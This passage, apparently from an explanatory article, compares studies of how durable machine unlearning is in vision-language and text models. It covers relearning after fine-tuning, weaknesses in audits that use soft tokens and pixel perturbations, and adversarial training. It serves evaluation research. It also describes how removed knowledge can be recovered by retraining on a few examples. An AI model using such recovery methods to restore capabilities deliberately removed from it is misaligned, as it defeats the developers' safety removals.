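Among the methods that left a usable model, MMUnlearner's forgetting lasted longest. Lin, Jia and colleagues report that it declined significantly at 50% of the photographs for the original question and at 75% for the reworded one. But forgetting on the original question had already dropped to 54.67% at 25%. At 50%, the model answered the reworded question correctly for none of the retained people, so its 99.33% forgetting on that question reflects a broken model. Gradient ascent looked completely durable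 up to 10% because it had also broken the model.

HFRU did well on the naming question until the training used a quarter of the photographs. But on yes/no questions, its forgetting fell from 96% to 38.67% after training on 1% of the photographs, while the model still confirmed every retained person's name. MMUnlearner's forgetting fell from 59% to 25%. With HFRU's first stage alone, forgetting fell less, from 91% to 73.67%. The second stage, which rewards refusals for faces, improved the initial scores but seems to have made the forgetting easier to undo, perhaps because a few examples are enough to reverse learned refusals.

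With more photographs, it becomes hard to tell whether the model is remembering the faces or learning them again. After training on 25% of them, HFRU's model named the three people in 97% of pictures, compared with 77% for the original model, and its recognition of the other people fell by half. It may have learned to answer with one of the three names. To tell which happened, the study needed a comparison model that had never learned these faces before training on the same photographs.

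### Training on unrelated pictures

Lin, Jia and colleagues also trained the models on 200 to 1,000 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches that showed none of the ten people. They report that this didn't restore the forgotten names but harmed retention. With 1,000 pictures, forgetting of names was at least as high as before for nearly every method, and retention had fallen to 46% for HFRU and 34% for MMUnlearner. Three methods scored exactly 14.29% (one in seven) on retention, which a model would score if it gave everyone the same retained person's name.

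The results with only 200 pictures are less reassuring. Forgetting on the naming question fell from 39.67% to 11.67% for WGA and from 99.67% to 72.67% for UNDIAL. UNDIAL's model also named the retained people in 97% of pictures, up from 3%. None of the 200 pictures showed any of these people, so UNDIAL must have hidden a great deal that it hadn't removed.

HFRU's forgetting on yes/no questions also fell, from 96% to 47.67%. The model may still have recognized the concept, or it may have become more likely to answer "yes" in general. Neither the study nor the HFRU paper includes questions with wrong names, which would help distinguish these explanations.

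The study lists AUVIC among the methods that edit the vision encoder but does not test it. The same five people wrote the study and the HFRU paper. They published the figures that count against HFRU, but in the discussion they don't mention its sharp drop on yes/no questions, and they describe encoder editing as making recovered cues harder to exploit.

### A different ranking

Wang, Niu and colleagues obtained a different ranking in December 2025 when they tested visual knowledge distillation, which keeps retained features close to the original encoder's. They retrained unlearned models for five passes over 20% of the forgotten visual data, then measured accuracy on image-based questions about the forgotten people.

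| Method | Before | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| MMUnlearner | 29.1% | 37.4% |
| MANU | 38.6% | 42.9% |
| Visual knowledge distillation | 29.3% | 30.6% |

Models treated with MMUnlearner regained the most forgotten knowledge in this study, but in the later study it was the most durable of the usable methods. The later study used real celebrities and open-ended answers, while this one probably used invented people and multiple-choice questions. Durability may depend on how a model originally learned a face.

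The result for visual knowledge distillation is almost too good. If the test included the questions used for retraining, a model that memorised only that fifth of the test would score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 29.3%, or about 43%. The actual score of 30.6% would then suggest that the model barely learned even its training examples. A durability test should first show that a model with no knowledge of the target can learn something from the same training.

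Wang, Niu and colleagues also tested their 2026 method, contrastive visual forgetting, under a milder kind of later training. They split the people to forget into five groups and removed one group after another. They found that later removals only mildly affected earlier ones, both for their own method and for the others they tested. This is useful for a developer who receives regular removal requests, but it was an easy test of durability because all of the training was meant to make the model forget.

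*Erase or Hide?* (2025), a study of text models, used a better design for separating recall from new learning. It used five common methods to remove a set of facts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, retrained the model on 10% or 30% of those facts, and tested it only on the rest. The model recovered a substantial amount of the facts it had not been retrained on. For faces, a developer could remove ten people, retrain the model on photographs of five, and test whether it could name the other five. Any of those names it recovered could not have come from the retraining.

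*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested on text models, including its own, withstood later fine-tuning. It also found that a developer who controls the weights can reapply the unlearning update after fine-tuning with little compute. That could work for a model offered through a commercial service, but it offers no protection once other people can download the weights.

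### Whether adversarial training should help

AUVIC's training on altered pictures should protect against small changes to a photograph, but it may not protect against later training, which changes the model's weights. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) also lists robustness to altered inputs and robustness to later fine-tuning as separate properties.

Resistance to pixel changes could still be related to resistance to later training. Suppose the model names Marrow when her score is above zero, and a permitted pixel change can raise the score by 1. Ordinary unlearning might stop at a score of −2. To keep the score at −2 under the worst pixel change, adversarial training has to lower it to −3 on the unaltered photograph. If each step of later training raises the score by 0.1, her name returns after 30 steps instead of 20. Adversarial training therefore delays the return by 10 steps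 but doesn't prevent it.

A stronger effect would require the encoder to lose the features that distinguish Marrow. In that case, retraining the model to name her should at first make it call similar-looking people "Tilda Marrow" too, because it could no longer tell them apart. Counting such mistakes during retraining would be a good test of the claim that AUVIC isolates the target. Chen and colleagues report no retraining or context tests. There seems to be no direct evidence that training against adversarial images makes the removal of a visual concept more durable.

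A low score on ordinary pictures is not enough to show that a concept has been removed. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) shows that slightly altered inputs can reveal differences between an unlearned model and a retrained one, even when the two are otherwise statistically indistinguishable.

### When an audit finds what isn't there

Tests can also make the opposite error. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which shares its first author with AUVIC, studies an audit that searches for an input to make a text model output the supposedly forgotten passage. The search adjusts soft tokens, which are vectors added to the prompt that needn't correspond to any word.

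Chen, Xu and colleagues tried this on facts about invented writers and counted how many soft tokens the search needed to get the text out of the model. With Llama 2, the average was 2.95 for a model trained on the facts, between 3.06 and 3.40 for models that had unlearned them by seven different methods, and 3.07 for a model that had never been trained on them. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the audit produced the text about as easily from a model that had never contained it.

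The search even made models output random strings, and one soft token was enough to produce 150 characters. This is possible because the auditor has to know the text to search for it, and the search can encode it in the input. A random string of 150 characters from an alphabet of 94 contains about 980 bits. A soft token for this model has 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at the usual precision, which is more than enough to hold the string.

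A photograph has even more, because AUVIC's limit of 8/255 allows each of its 338,688 colour values to take about 17 levels, which gives nearly 1.4 million bits. An auditor could probably find a pixel change that makes a model output "Tilda Marrow" even if the model had never seen her, so finding one doesn't show that an edited model still remembers her. The auditor should run the same search on a model that never learned her face. If there isn't one, the auditor should compare how hard it is to make the edited model give her name for photographs of her and for photographs of strangers.

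Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) test image generators for the same problem in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*. They add noise to a picture of the erased concept drawn by the original model, then have the edited model remove the noise without a text prompt. If a classifier still recognises the concept in the result, they conclude that the edited model has kept it. By this measure, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which both train against adversarial inputs, had hidden their target concepts without removing them.

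But the noisy picture may still contain the outline of, say, a golf ball, and a model that had never learned about golf balls might restore it too. Deng and colleagues did not test such a model. They also define one of their two scores as similarity to the original picture. A high score would normally mean that the model had redrawn the concept, but they interpret it as successful removal. In their main test on objects, the models edited with AdvUnlearn and STEREO still drew recognisable targets from ordinary prompts in about 70% of cases, so there was little hidden knowledge for an audit to uncover. Deng and colleagues did not test whether later fine-tuning would bring the concepts back, for these methods or their own.

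An audit can also be checked against what a model does in ordinary use. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) measures how strongly an image generator has to be steered before it draws a concept that was erased from it. Zhu compared this score with how often detectors not used in the audit found the concept in 1,500 new pictures per model. Across 18 combinations of concept and erasure method, models that were harder to steer produced the concept less often, with a rank correlation of −0.76. For Marrow, the equivalent check would be whether an audit score predicts how often the model names her in new photographs.
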